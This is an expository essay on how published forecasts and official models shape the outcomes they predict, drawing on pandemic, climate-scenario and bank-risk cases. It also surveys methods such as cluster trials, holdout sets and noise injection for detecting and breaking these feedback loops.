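Public policy forecasts are usually published, so they can change what citizens do as well as what ministers do. The models behind them often determine which options ministers can compare. Unlike job applicants, who exist whether or not a firm scores them, a climate policy may come to a minister's attention only because somebody simulated it. If nobody has simulated a policy, ministers have no estimate of its cost to compare with those of other policies.

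### A pandemic forecast that people acted on

On 16 March 2020, a team at Imperial College London published Report 9, which projected the course of COVID-19 in Britain and the United States. The team's model, CovidSim, simulates people who can infect one another at home, at school, at work and in the wider community. Report 9 projected about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain if nobody changed their behaviour, and about 250,000 if measures slowed the epidemic without stopping it. Even with those measures, peak demand for intensive care would be at least eight times what hospitals could provide. The team called suppression "the only viable strategy at the current time".

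Van Basshuysen, White and colleagues (2021), in *Three Ways in Which Pandemic Models May Perform a Pandemic*, argue that Imperial's model may have influenced the government's scientific advisers (SAGE), its ministers and the public. SAGE at first listed possible measures without recommending a goal. By 9 March it had endorsed slowing the epidemic but left the choice of measures open. On 18 March, two days after first discussing Imperial's paper, it advised closing schools immediately. The philosopher Jonathan Birch, whose account van Basshuysen and colleagues follow, suggests that some SAGE members first grasped the size of the problem from Imperial's projections, which included a graph comparing the demand for critical-care beds with the supply.

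The report's effect on ministers is clearer than its effect on the public. The government changed its strategy as soon as the report came out and adopted almost all the recommended measures within days. In many places people reduced their contacts before any rule required it, but they may have been reacting to news of infections and deaths rather than to a model.

If people did react to the projections, they may have changed one of the model's inputs. CovidSim's results depend heavily on a parameter for how much social distancing reduces contact. For much of the pandemic, Germany let a household meet one additional person at a time. Someone could obey this rule by seeing a different friend every night or by always seeing the same one, but the virus would spread much faster if people kept seeing different friends. A frightening forecast might persuade people to see only the same friend, which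 would make the rule more effective than the modellers had assumed.

The projection of 510,000 deaths from COVID-19 assumed that Britain would do nothing. Britain locked down, and by the end of 2020 the United Kingdom had recorded more than 70,000 deaths. Critics have taken gaps like this as evidence that such models were too pessimistic. But van Basshuysen and colleagues distinguish a prediction of what will happen from a projection of what would happen under stated conditions. If those conditions never held, events can't refute the projection.

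They can't confirm it either. Suppose a model projects 500,000 deaths without a lockdown and 50,000 with one. The government orders a lockdown, and 50,000 people die. The table shows two situations in which this could happen.

| | People wait for orders | People stay at home anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths with a lockdown (observed) | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Deaths without a lockdown (never observed) | 500,000 | 150,000 |
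| Lives the lockdown saved | 450,000 | 100,000 |

The records support the model's forecast for the policy the government chose, but they would be the same whether its estimate of the benefit was right or more than four times too high.

Joseph Friedman and colleagues, who compared international forecasts of COVID-19 deaths in 2021, suggested judging policy models by how accurately they estimate the difference between two scenarios. Ministers need that estimate, but as the researchers concede, it is hard to establish what would have happened in the scenario that did not occur. Comparisons with other countries help only a little. Sweden, which relied mostly on voluntary measures, had far more deaths per head in 2020 than Norway but fewer than Britain, so both supporters and opponents of lockdowns can find a comparison that suits them.

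A successful warning may also make the next one less persuasive, as with the hospital that switches off a useful sepsis alarm. In September 2020 SAGE called for a short "circuit-breaker" lockdown, and the government refused. Van Basshuysen and colleagues think controversy over Imperial's earlier projections may have contributed to the refusal.

They propose judging epidemic models partly by their effects, much as we might credit a doctor whose warning persuades a patient to stop smoking, but they don't want modellers to adjust forecasts to produce a preferred response. The proposal is reasonable, but it requires knowing how many people would have died without the model. A good effect is also weak evidence that the model was right, because a grossly exaggerated forecast might also have frightened people into safer behaviour.

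### How carbon removal became a standard assumption

Climate modellers must wait longer for evidence because many of their scenarios run to 2100. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses research for governments, relies on integrated assessment models for these scenarios. These models combine simplified accounts of the economy, energy, land use and the climate, and many of them calculate the cheapest way to meet a target.

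Scenarios that limit warming to 2°C often depend on bioenergy with carbon capture and storage, or BECCS. Crops absorb carbon dioxide as they grow, a power station burns them, and its operators capture and bury the carbon dioxide. *The politics of anticipation* (Beck and Mahony, 2018) traces how this largely untested idea became a routine part of climate planning.

In 2007 experts met to plan a small set of standard greenhouse gas pathways for the IPCC's next assessment. They defined each pathway by how much extra energy the atmosphere would trap in 2100, and they disagreed about whether the lowest should be 2.9 or 2.6 watts per square metre. Only one modelling group had produced a 2.6 pathway, and that group doubted it was technically feasible. But some participants argued that leaving it out would itself be a political decision, because governments would then never consider the most ambitious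 option.

RCP2.6 entered the standard set of pathways after a committee checked its logic and calculations and four other modelling teams reproduced it. These checks showed that the pathway followed from its assumptions, but not that anyone could build bioenergy with carbon capture and storage (BECCS) on the required scale. All four teams also relied on BECCS, so their results did not independently test whether this was possible.

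Beck and Mahony argue that RCP2.6 then influenced political decisions. By indicating that the world could still meet the 2°C target, it informed the Paris Agreement of 2015, in which governments promised to keep warming "well below" that level. Governments had come to expect that large-scale carbon removal would help them keep the promise. Denmark and Sweden have since awarded subsidies to BECCS projects, but the technology is still used on a very small scale. *The State of Carbon Dioxide Removal*, a 2024 assessment, estimated that all the newer removal methods together, including BECCS, removed about 1.3 million tonnes a year, whereas scenarios often assume that BECCS alone will remove billions of tonnes a year.

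Models favour later removal partly because they discount future costs. Suppose cutting a tonne of emissions costs $50 today, while removing a tonne in 55 years will cost $200. At a discount rate of 5% a year, the later cost counts as only about $14 today, so the lowest-cost pathway relies on later removal. At 1%, it counts as about $116, and the lowest-cost pathway cuts emissions now. A minister who sees only the resulting pathway may not realise that it depends on the choice of discount rate.

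Climate scenarios that assume bioenergy with carbon capture and storage (BECCS) will work could help create the need for it, although assuming that it will work does not make it work. Suppose the world can emit another 800 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide and still meet its target, and currently emits 40 billion a year. If emissions fall in a straight line to zero over 40 years, they will total 800 billion tonnes. If governments expect to remove carbon later and wait ten years before starting the same decline, the total will be 1,200 billion. They will then have to remove 400 billion tonnes to meet the target, and the scenario that assumed large-scale removal will seem to have been realistic.

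Beck and Mahony cite warnings of this kind, including one from Europe's science academies, but don't measure how many emission cuts governments have postponed because of the scenarios. Governments had other reasons to delay. Some carbon removal also seems physically necessary. The IPCC concluded in 2022 that reaching net zero would require it because some emissions, such as those from farming and aviation, are very hard to eliminate.

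Modellers have partly accepted the criticism. *A review of criticisms of integrated assessment models* (2019) concludes that the models remain essential because they can compare many technologies and policies within one consistent framework, but that researchers should increasingly supplement them with other methods. Beck and Mahony acknowledge that modellers know their models' weaknesses and try to explain them, but that the caveats often do not reach policymakers. Low and Schäfer (2020), in *Is bio-energy carbon capture and storage (BECCS) feasible?*, found that modellers and critics also disagree about how science and policy should influence each other. Better data on BECCS would not settle that disagreement.

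The IPCC also gave governments a wider choice of pathways. Its 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming highlighted four, whose use of bioenergy with carbon capture and storage (BECCS) over the century ranged from none to almost 1,200 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. The pathway without BECCS required a steep fall in energy demand, which may be just as hard to achieve as large-scale BECCS, but governments could now compare the two.

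### Bank risk models that fail together

Banks get results every day, which should make their models much easier to check. Since the 1990s, regulators have let large banks use their own models to help calculate how much capital they need to absorb trading losses. The usual measure is value at risk, or VaR. If a bank's one-day VaR at the 99% level is $10 million, its model gives a 1% chance of losing more than that in a day. Losses should exceed VaR on two or three days out of 250 trading days. Regulators count these days, called exceptions, and require more capital from banks that have too many.

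Daníelsson (2001), in *The Emperor has no Clothes*, objects that most such models treat the market like the weather, which forecasters can't change. This does little harm in calm periods, when some people buy while others sell, but in a crisis nearly everyone wants to sell. Daníelsson cites a study in which the correlation between American and German share prices was about 9% in months when both markets rose and 52% when both fell. A bank that relied on data from calm periods would greatly overestimate how well its German shares would protect it from an American crash.

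Banks that follow similar models can make a crisis worse. During the Russian financial crisis of 1998, the volatility of some assets rose from 16 to 40. In a simple value-at-risk (VaR) model, measured risk is proportional to volatility multiplied by the size of the holding, so a bank already at its risk limit would have to sell 60% of such an asset. One bank could do this without much effect on the price, but if many sell at once, the price drops, measured volatility rises again, and they have to sell more.

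Daníelsson believes this happened in 1998, much as portfolio insurance had worsened the crash of 1987. He doesn't estimate how much of the fall in prices it caused, and he accepts that banks would want to reduce their risks in a crisis even without such rules.

The same process might produce data that confirm the models in good times. When measured risk is low, banks can hold more, and their steady buying may help keep the market calm. But the models were not uniformly accurate even then. Daníelsson tested common types on prices from the 1990s by comparing the number of exceptions with the number expected. For one widely used type, the ratio of actual to expected exceptions, which should have been 1, ranged from 0.37 to 2.18 depending on the asset and the amount of past data.

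Banks' value-at-risk (VaR) models failed together in March 2020. *Banks' Backtesting Exceptions during the COVID-19 Crash* (Abboud, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) found that the most important American banks averaged 6.3 exceptions in the first quarter, when the models implied fewer than one. A bank's capital requirement depends on its VaR and on a multiplier that rises from 3 to 4 as exceptions accumulate. Six exceptions raise it to 3.5. Regulators feared that higher requirements would make banks lend less as the economy collapsed, so they temporarily stopped the multiplier from rising. Later they removed every exception between 6 and 27 March from the count. The relief reduced requirements by about $3.3 billion, or 9%. The Bank of England's *Temporary approach to VAR back-testing exceptions* let British banks offset any increase caused by exceptions by reducing another capital requirement.

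Abboud and colleagues, who worked at the Federal Reserve, blamed extraordinary markets more than faulty models. They tested several standard alternatives on a simple portfolio, and even the best had six exceptions. This is good evidence that the banks' models were no worse than others of the same kind, but a weaker defence of the whole approach, because people need a model of rare losses most when markets are extraordinary. Regulators had a strong reason to relax the capital requirement, but they could have kept it relaxed for longer without removing the models' worst three weeks from the official count.

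The episode doesn't support every part of Daníelsson's account. Trading volumes rose in March 2020, and the largest banks earned more from new trades than they lost on their existing holdings. Abboud and colleagues did not test whether risk limits had forced anyone to sell.

More recent theoretical work asks whether AI will make such crises more likely. In Danielsson and Uthemann (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, investors must decide whether to stay in a market or run. A crisis occurs if the share who run exceeds the strength of the financial system, measured from 0 to 1. AI investors always get out in time, while human investors succeed only with probability p. If μ is the share of investors that are AI systems, a crisis occurs whenever the system's strength is below

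θ* = (c/b) × [(1 − μ)p + μ]

where c is the cost of staying and b is the payoff from staying if there is no crisis. Suppose c/b is 0.5 and p is 0.6. With only human investors, the threshold is 0.30. If half the investors are AI systems, it rises to 0.40, so a financial system with a strength of 0.35 would survive in the first case and collapse in the second.

Danielsson and Uthemann also describe how AI could gain authority before it deserves it. Firms see it do well at simple, repetitive tasks and gradually trust it with more important ones. But each crisis differs from earlier ones, and past data can't show how future politicians and regulators will respond. A good record in ordinary times may lead firms to rely on AI in a crisis, when it is least reliable. *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (Meng and Chen, 2026) presents a single model that combines herding, growing human dependence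 on AI, and predictions that influence the market. Both papers show how the loop could work without establishing how strong it is in real markets.

### The Lucas critique

Daníelsson compares bank risk models with the economic models that governments relied on before the 1970s. The economist Robert Lucas explained in 1976 why such models could mislead policymakers. People's decisions depend partly on government policy, so a relationship estimated under one policy may not hold under another. This is known as the Lucas critique.

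Suppose unemployment depends on whether inflation is higher than people expected:

unemployment = 5% − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

In a hypothetical country, inflation has averaged 2% for years, people expect 2%, and unemployment is usually 5%. In the occasional year when inflation reaches 4%, unemployment falls to 4%. An economist studying these records correctly finds that each extra point of inflation has gone with half a point less unemployment. The government then raises inflation to 6% permanently, hoping for unemployment of 3%. Once people expect 6% inflation, unemployment returns to 5%, but inflation stays at 6%.

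The economist's forecast failed because people adjusted to the new policy, and it would have failed even if nobody had seen or believed it. A model that is subject to the Lucas critique usually makes a visible error once the policy changes, whereas the problem with a self-fulfilling forecast doesn't show in the data. The same model can have both problems. The radiotherapy centre's updated model, for example, correctly predicted survival while doctors withheld treatment, but it would have been wrong as soon as they began treating everyone again.

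Daníelsson also cites a related observation by the economist Charles Goodhart, that a statistical relationship tends to break down when governments use it for policy. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) presents unusually good evidence of this from Germany. From 2007, large banks there could use their own estimates of borrowers' chances of default to set capital requirements for loans. Regulators approved the models behind these estimates one portfolio at a time, so two banks might lend to the same firm in the same year, but only one bank's estimate would affect its capital requirement.

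Banks' estimates of default risk were 22–29% lower when they affected capital requirements. The banks charged similar or higher interest on these loans, which suggests that they knew the risks. Behn and colleagues calculate that using actual default rates would have raised the capital required for loans under the new system by €34.7 billion, or 76%. The errors were larger for loans made after the reform, so the rules seem to have changed how banks assessed new borrowers, rather than simply leading them to lower their estimates when a loan moved to the new system. The forecasts were not self-fulfilling, because low estimates did not prevent defaults, and the error eventually became visible in the default records.

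One response to the Lucas critique, now used by economists and some epidemiologists, is to model how people will react to a new policy instead of assuming that they will behave as before. This makes a model more suitable for comparing policies, but the modellers must estimate those reactions, often to a policy that nobody has tried.

### Do official models suppress rival views?

An official model can make alternatives harder to pursue even if nobody tries to silence its critics, because regulators may require results in a form that only certain methods can supply. For example, international banking rules required VaR over ten days. Most banks calculated this by multiplying their one-day figure by the square root of 10, which turns $1 million into about $3.2 million. Daníelsson thought $1.5 million or $6 million could be just as plausible. Risk managers told him they knew the method was flawed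 but used it because regulators wanted a ten-day figure. Most regulators also refused to let banks use more than about a year of past data, although in his tests longer records gave steadier forecasts that were no less accurate.

Official baselines have a subtler effect. Once many climate researchers use the same pathways, a study that uses them is easier to compare with other work than a study of a different future. Van Basshuysen and colleagues raise a similar concern that epidemic models may have directed attention to deaths and hospital beds and away from economic and psychological harm.

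Competing models can also be expensive. German regulators let banks use their own credit estimates only if they had a costly risk-management system, and some banks came to maintain more than 100 models. Only the largest banks took part, and their lending then grew by about 9% relative to that of the others. The smaller banks couldn't afford to take part, though they had not been shown to judge borrowers less well.

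However, official models have attracted plenty of competition and open criticism. During the pandemic, the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected forecasts from more than 90 research groups, and Estee Cramer and colleagues reported in 2022 that a combination of them was more consistently accurate than the individual models. These forecasts predicted deaths a few weeks ahead, which are much easier to check than projections of what a lockdown would achieve. Critics of BECCS published in leading journals, and the IPCC responded to them. The British government at first rejected its advisers' case for a second lockdown.

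Regulators have sometimes accepted rival views. Daníelsson pointed out in 2001 that VaR does not measure how large the losses beyond its threshold might be, and that expected shortfall, the average of those losses, avoids this problem. The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, adopted expected shortfall for market-risk capital only in 2016, after a global financial crisis, and regulators still use VaR to test banks' models.

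Most of the evidence on whether official models suppress alternatives comes from case studies. Beck and Mahony reconstruct one decision about climate pathways, and van Basshuysen and colleagues concentrate on one epidemic model. Both give plausible accounts of how a model shaped a debate, but researchers tend to choose such cases because the model was influential, and have less reason to write about models that ministers ignored. Behn and colleagues measured what happened to lending, not to dissenting opinions. To estimate how often official models suppress alternatives, someone would need to follow a broad sample of models, including those that had little influence, and track competing research before and after governments adopted each model.

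Forecasts seem easier to correct when people other than the forecasters collect the outcomes and the figures arrive quickly, as happened with two models that institutions later abandoned. Google Flu Trends estimated flu cases from people's searches, and in the winter of 2012–13 its figures were at times about twice those of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Google stopped publishing them in 2015. The University of Washington's first COVID-19 model, which White House officials cited, fitted a curve to deaths in places where the epidemic had begun earlier. After criticism, the university replaced it within about two months.

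In 2025, Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw* reported on Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair model for deciding which welfare applications to investigate. Such a model can easily seem more accurate than it is, because officials find errors only in the applications they examine. The city tested the model in a pilot on real applications before deciding whether to adopt it. The model was biased in new ways and no better than the caseworkers, so the city dropped it.

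## How to detect the loop and break it

Amsterdam tested its welfare model before relying on it. Testing is harder for an organisation that has acted on a model's predictions for years, because its records already contain the model's effects. Most organisations monitor a model's accuracy, which takes little effort and catches some faults, such as a broken data feed. But, as with the sepsis alarm, monitoring accuracy doesn't identify why it changed. Fybish and Susnjak distinguish changes with outside causes, such as an ageing population, from changes that the model causes.

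Retraining on the latest data treats both causes alike. In *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020) call this naive updating and find that the scores may then settle or keep alternating, as in the earlier retraining examples.

*Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of the first case, presented here with a few invented details. A patient has a 50% risk of a blood clot without treatment and a 10% risk with full treatment, and doctors match the strength of the treatment to the score. A score of 50% leads to half-strength treatment, which lowers the risk to 30%. The updated score is therefore 30%, so similar patients get weaker treatment and their risk rises to 38%. After a few more updates, the score settles near 36%. It then matches the outcomes, so the model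 passes an accuracy check, even though doctors are treating patients whose untreated risk is 50% as if it were 36%.

A hospital could monitor patients' health instead. Van Amsterdam and colleagues think this may sometimes be worth requiring, but warn that a comparison of outcomes before and after deployment also includes the effects of everything else that changed in the meantime. If the hospital hired more nurses in the month it installed the model, it can't tell whether the nurses or the model helped. It needs a comparison group of patients treated during the same period whose care the model did not influence.

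### Giving the model to some decision-makers and not others

A cluster randomised trial provides such a group. Researchers randomly assign the model to half of the participating hospitals, wards or teams of doctors, then compare the average outcomes of all patients in the two halves. Randomising individual patients would be less reliable, because a doctor who sees scores for some patients may learn what the scores depend on and apply that knowledge to the rest.

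The result doesn't depend on how accurate the model appears. In the radiotherapy example, 60% of patients would survive in hospitals without the model and 45% in hospitals with it, even though the model's AUC is high.

These trials need many patients, because people treated in the same place tend to have similar outcomes. The number of patients needed rises by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of patients per hospital and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two patients in the same hospital. With 20 hospitals, 50 patients in each and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 3.45. The 1,000 patients then provide only as much information as about 290 who were randomised individually. The margin of error on the difference in survival would be about 11 percentage points, so the trial would probably detect the 15-point loss but would usually miss a 5-point one.

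A cluster trial measures the effect of having access to a model, which includes how doctors respond to it. If they ignore a good model, the trial will show no benefit. Van Amsterdam and colleagues add that such a trial can't directly confirm the model's predictions about individual treatments, because doctors still choose who gets which treatment. Patients may also disagree about how to weigh longer survival against side effects, so researchers must account for those preferences.

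Analysts can sometimes use an old trial of the treatment to answer the question before anyone deploys the model. They pick out the patients whose randomly assigned treatment matched what a policy would have recommended, and calculate those patients' average outcome. Suppose an earlier trial gave radiotherapy to a random half of 1,000 patients, and half of each group had fast-growing tumours.

| Policy | Patients whose treatment matched it | Survival |
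|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 250 slow-growing, treated; 250 fast-growing, treated | 60% |
| Treat only slow-growing tumours, as the model implies | 250 slow-growing, treated; 250 fast-growing, untreated | 45% |
| Treat only fast-growing tumours | 250 slow-growing, untreated; 250 fast-growing, treated | 60% |

The centre could have learned from this table that the model's policy would lead to more deaths, and that the opposite policy would halve the number of treatments without reducing survival. The method requires a trial that recorded tumour growth, and it assumes that doctors would follow the policy exactly.

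### The price of a comparison group

A firm with a single office can't randomise between offices, but it can hire some of the applicants it would normally reject. Take the firm that hires 200 people through interviews, of whom 80% succeed. Suppose it also hires 50 rejected applicants at random, gives them the same training, and finds that 35 succeed. The 95% interval for the success rate among rejected applicants is

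0.70 ± 1.96 × √(0.70 × 0.30 / 50)

or about 57% to 83%. This is enough to refute a manager who believed that most rejected applicants would fail. It doesn't settle whether the interviews work, because 80% is inside the interval. If the rejected applicants were just as good as the others, 35 or fewer successes would still occur about 6% of the time.

The 80% is also uncertain, since it comes from only 200 people. The table accounts for both sources of error and shows what would happen if the firm hired 500 rejected applicants and the same share succeeded. The last column compares the number of failures with the number expected if the firm filled those jobs with people as good as the original 200.

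| Rejected applicants hired | Successes | 95% interval for their success rate | 95% interval for the advantage of selected applicants | Extra failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 35 | 57% to 83% | −4 to 24 points | 5 |
| 500 | 350 | 66% to 74% | 3 to 17 points | 50 |

With 500 hires, the firm can be fairly confident that the selected applicants do better, but the advantage could still be small or large. The tenfold increase in hires only halves the width of the interval around the estimated advantage, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the 200 selected employees. The extra 50 failures may be acceptable in a call centre but not in an operating theatre. A firm could spread the hires over ten years, but the job might change in that time.

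Neither experiment would work if the firm drew only from applicants who had narrowly missed selection, because they are probably better than the other rejected applicants. The supervisors who judge performance also shouldn't know who was hired at random, since their expectations could influence their ratings.

### Updating a model on people it has not influenced

A comparison group can also provide data for the next version of a model. Liley and colleagues suggested this briefly, and Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues developed it into a full procedure.

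1. Shortly before an update, the organisation chooses some people at random and does not calculate scores for them. They form the holdout set.
2. Staff treat these people according to ordinary good practice.
3. Analysts fit the new model only to the holdout set.
4. The organisation uses the new model for everyone else until it is time for another update.

In the blood clot example, this would restore the correct score of 50%. Patients who were scored but not treated can't serve as a substitute, because doctors may have left them untreated for seeming healthier than their records suggested.

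People in the holdout set lose the benefit of the score, while a small holdout set makes the next score less accurate for everybody else. Suppose each person without a score has d more expected cases of illness than someone with a perfect score, and a score fitted to n people adds a/n cases per person through its errors. In a population of N, the total number of extra cases is

dn + (a/n)(N − n)

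which is lowest when n = √(aN/d). With N = 400,000, d = 0.002 and a = 0.5, the best size is 10,000.

| Size of holdout set | Extra cases in the holdout set | Extra cases among everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 | 200 | 202 |
| 5,000 | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| 10,000 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| 20,000 | 40 | 10 | 50 |

A holdout set that is 5,000 patients too small does as much harm here as one that is 10,000 too large, which fits Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues' advice to err on the large side. The best size grows with the square root of the population, so a country with four times as many patients needs to hold out only twice as many.

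Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues applied their method to a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin makes less likely. They assumed an update every five years in a population with 80,000 pregnancies a year. One way of estimating the best size gave 10,271 women out of about 400,000, with a 90% interval from 8,103 to 12,438, and another gave 13,313. The expected number of cases differed by only 8 out of more than 8,000, so the exact size matters little. They did not have the original patient data and used synthetic data to estimate how quickly the score would improve, so a health service would have to repeat the calculation with its own records.

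Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues defend withholding a useful score from thousands of pregnant women on the grounds that the score would otherwise gradually become wrong for all 400,000. They proved that, if risks drift over time and a more accurate score prevents more harm, total harm grows at least in proportion to the population under every strategy they considered without a holdout set. With a holdout set and suitably frequent updates, total harm can be kept to about four times as much in a population eight times as large. They accept that this argument fails where it would be intolerable for even one person to go without a score. A holdout set is easier to accept for tooth decay, where ordinary practice already finds most cases.

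The method also depends on the score having no influence on the holdout set, but doctors who have used the score for years may remember which patients it marks as high-risk. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues don't think this is serious if the doctors' new habits last, because those habits then become part of ordinary practice. If the habits don't last, separate staff could treat the patients in the holdout set.

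### Small random changes to predictions

Organisations often run many models that feed into one another, and nobody may know where a loop could form. *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors* (Wager, Chamandy and colleagues, 2014) proposes a test that works without this knowledge. Its example is a search engine that predicts which results are news. The engine has learned that news gets many clicks, so it features the results it predicts are news. Those results then get more clicks, which makes them look even more like news the next day.

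The test adds a small random number to each prediction before the system acts on it. The analyst then checks whether the next prediction for the same item tends to be higher when the random number was higher. Because the number is random, any relationship must come from the system acting on the altered prediction. If adding 1 to today's prediction raises tomorrow's by 0.2, the loop gain for that item is 0.2.

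The standard error of this estimate is roughly

s / (σ√n)

where s is the ordinary variation in the next prediction, σ is the size of the added noise and n is the number of items. With s = 1, σ = 0.1 and 50,000 items, the margin of error is about 0.09, too large to detect a gain of 0.05. The analyst can improve on this without adding more noise. Today's original prediction usually explains much of tomorrow's, and subtracting that part might reduce s to 0.3 and the margin to 0.03.

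Wager and colleagues tried the method in a pilot study based on a model in use at a search engine. Its engineers were about to connect the model more closely to other predictive systems and worried about creating bad feedback loops. The pilot used about 100,000 items from historical logs, half to fit the model and half to test for feedback. The researchers added artificial feedback using about half a dozen rules, which they chose to break one of the method's assumptions, that feedback simply adds to the prediction that would have occurred without it. The method still recovered the general shape of the feedback. This is encouraging, but the researchers did not run the test on live users, so it shows only that the method can find feedback they added themselves.

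A positive result shows that a loop exists, but not whether it does harm. A negative result can be misleading. If a lender refuses everyone with a score above 60, adding 1 to a score of 40 changes nothing, so the test would provide little information about most applicants. It could also miss a loop that works through retraining, because when a model learns from everybody's data at once, altering one person's prediction slightly changes everyone's later predictions instead of mainly changing that person's.

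### Recording every prediction

None of this is possible if nobody keeps the predictions. Also in 2022, Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, worked out when such records are enough to estimate how predictions affect outcomes. They fit a second model that takes both a person's features x and the recorded prediction p as inputs, and try to estimate

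M(x, p) = the average outcome for people with features x if they receive prediction p

An analyst who knew M could calculate the effects of a new model before deploying it.

Records alone can't separate the effect of a prediction from the effect of the features behind it if the old model always made the same prediction for people with the same features. Suppose a lender's score is a borrower's debt ratio x, and borrowers default at a rate of 0.5x. The debt may cause all of these defaults, or it may cause 0.2x while the higher interest that comes with a high score causes the other 0.3x. Both explanations fit the records equally well, however many loans the lender makes. But if the lender gave everyone a score of zero, defaults would stay at 0.5x under the first explanation and fall to 0.2x under the second.

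Mendler-Dünner and colleagues found three situations in which the effect can be recovered. The simplest is when the predictions contain some randomness, for instance because the organisation adds noise to protect privacy. Another is when predictions come in a few categories. For example, a lender might charge a higher interest rate to everyone with a risk score of 60 or above. Borrowers who score 59 and 60 are nearly alike, so a jump in defaults from 12% to 16% between them would come mostly from the higher rate. This comparison fails if loan officers can move applicants across the cutoff, and it provides little information about borrowers who score 30.

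In the third situation, the old model is more complicated than the real relationship between features and outcomes. If defaults rise and fall with quirks in the score that are absent from the effect of debt itself, the score must be causing those changes. The analyst has to assume that the real relationship is simple, which is hard to check from the same data.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested these results by adding simulated effects to American census data. In all three situations, using the old prediction as an input removed most or all of the extra error that otherwise appeared under a new model. When none of the three applied, using it increased the error. An analyst therefore has to know how the old predictions were produced before trusting the second model.

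The theory assumes that one person's prediction doesn't affect anyone else's outcome. Zillow's estimates break this assumption, because the price of one house influences the estimates for neighbouring houses. Even so, storing the predictions takes little effort, and nobody can recreate them if the organisation has deleted the model that made them.

### Predicting the outcome of each decision

Developers can build a model that predicts what would happen under each available decision, instead of repairing one that predicts what usually happens. A doctor could then compare a patient's expected survival with surgery and with radiotherapy. Such a model is hard to build because the patients who had surgery in the past differed from those who had radiotherapy.

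Suppose neither treatment is better, but younger patients live longer and are more likely to have surgery.

| | Surgery: survived / treated | Radiotherapy: survived / treated |
|---|---|---|
| Younger patients | 64 / 80 (80%) | 16 / 20 (80%) |
| Older patients | 10 / 20 (50%) | 40 / 80 (50%) |
| All patients | 74 / 100 (74%) | 56 / 100 (56%) |

A model that leaves out age will give surgery an 18-point advantage that it does not have. Age is a confounder, something that influences both the treatment and the outcome. If the records include every confounder, a model can adjust for them. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend drawing a diagram of which variables cause which, so other doctors can see the analyst's assumptions and object if something is missing.

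When a confounder is missing, the analyst may find a stand-in for it, or use something that affected the outcome only through the treatment, such as the random assignment of cases to judges. A sensitivity analysis can then show how strong an unrecorded confounder would have to be to overturn the result. Van Amsterdam and colleagues acknowledge that these methods only partly make up for the missing evidence, because each relies on an assumption that the data can't fully confirm. A randomised trial of the treatments is still the best way to check the predictions.

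According to one recommendation, developers can build an ordinary predictive model if it would be cheap to run a cluster trial of whether the model helps. If a trial would be expensive or unethical, it is better to start with a model of each decision's effects.

### When nobody can randomise

No hospital could decide at random whether to withdraw life support. A lender faces legal obstacles to setting interest rates at random, as Mendler-Dünner and colleagues point out, and a government can't lock down half of a country's households to test an epidemic model. Limited randomisation may still be possible. If a hospital can install a new model in only three wards a month, it can randomise the order and compare the early wards with the late ones. If there isn't enough of a treatment for everyone who would benefit, a lottery among similar patients may be as fair as any other method.

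Otherwise, researchers can look for events that changed the predictions without changing the people or homes being assessed. Zillow's algorithm updates changed its house price estimates, and a fault at the child-welfare hotline changed the scores from its risk tool. Such events are easier to study if the organisation has recorded the date of every update, fault and interruption. The main danger is that something else changed at the same time, such as a new training course starting on the day of the update.

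Comparing decision-makers, such as strict and lenient judges, provides somewhat weaker evidence because the researcher has to assume that they received similar cases. The comparison also provides no information about the people whom even the most lenient judge jailed.

Expert review is often the only option for cases with no outcome, as in Elmer and colleagues' study of patients who died after doctors withdrew life support. Including some cases with known outcomes, as they did, at least partly checks the experts' judgement.

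### Rival models, recorded dissent and advance tests

The people who would have to pay for these methods often chose the model themselves. The cost is also immediate, while the benefit is that they might find a mistake. An organisation can make these checks harder to neglect by building them into its routines.

An organization could fund a rival model and let it make a random 10% of the decisions. The rival needs its own decisions because a stable model will outperform any competitor on data shaped by the stable model's decisions. The rival's developers should also use different information where they can, or the two models may make the same mistakes.

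Staff can write down their own predictions before they see the model's. This takes little time and gives human judgement the track record it usually lacks. But where the model decides whom to hire, nobody finds out whether a recruiter who disagreed was right, because her preferred candidate doesn't get the job. The firm could toss a coin to decide whenever the two disagree. Every job would still go to the first choice of either the recruiter or the model, so the firm should make fewer bad hires than if it hired rejected applicants at random. With 100 disagreements and a success rate of around 75%, the margin of error on the difference in success rate between the recruiter's choices and the model's would be about 17 percentage points, so the firm would have to continue for several years unless one did much better than the other.

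Appointing someone to argue against the model is probably a poor substitute for people who really doubt it. In an experiment published in 2001, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that sincere dissent led groups to better solutions than a devil's advocate did.

An organisation can also state before deployment what result would make it give the model up. That result must be more likely if the model is bad. For example, a hospital could commit to dropping an alarm if, after a year, wards with it have no fewer emergencies than wards without it, provided that the wards were assigned at random. Survival among patients with a poor prognosis would not be a useful test in a hospital that withdraws their life support, because they would probably die even if the prognosis was wrong. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues also urge developers to plan how they will update a score before they deploy it, since a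 holdout set is easier to arrange before everyone depends on the score.

There is some evidence from medicine that advance statements matter. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin reported in 2015 that 17 of 30 large American trials of heart disease treatments published before 2000 found a significant benefit. Only 2 of 25 later trials did, after researchers had begun to register their main outcome in advance. Other things changed too, such as the quality of the standard care that researchers compared new treatments with.

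### What the law requires

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, explicitly mentions feedback loops. Developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after release must prevent biased outputs from entering the data the system later uses, or make this as unlikely as possible. They must also take suitable measures against any such loops. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists software for sorting CVs and scoring credit among the high-risk uses.

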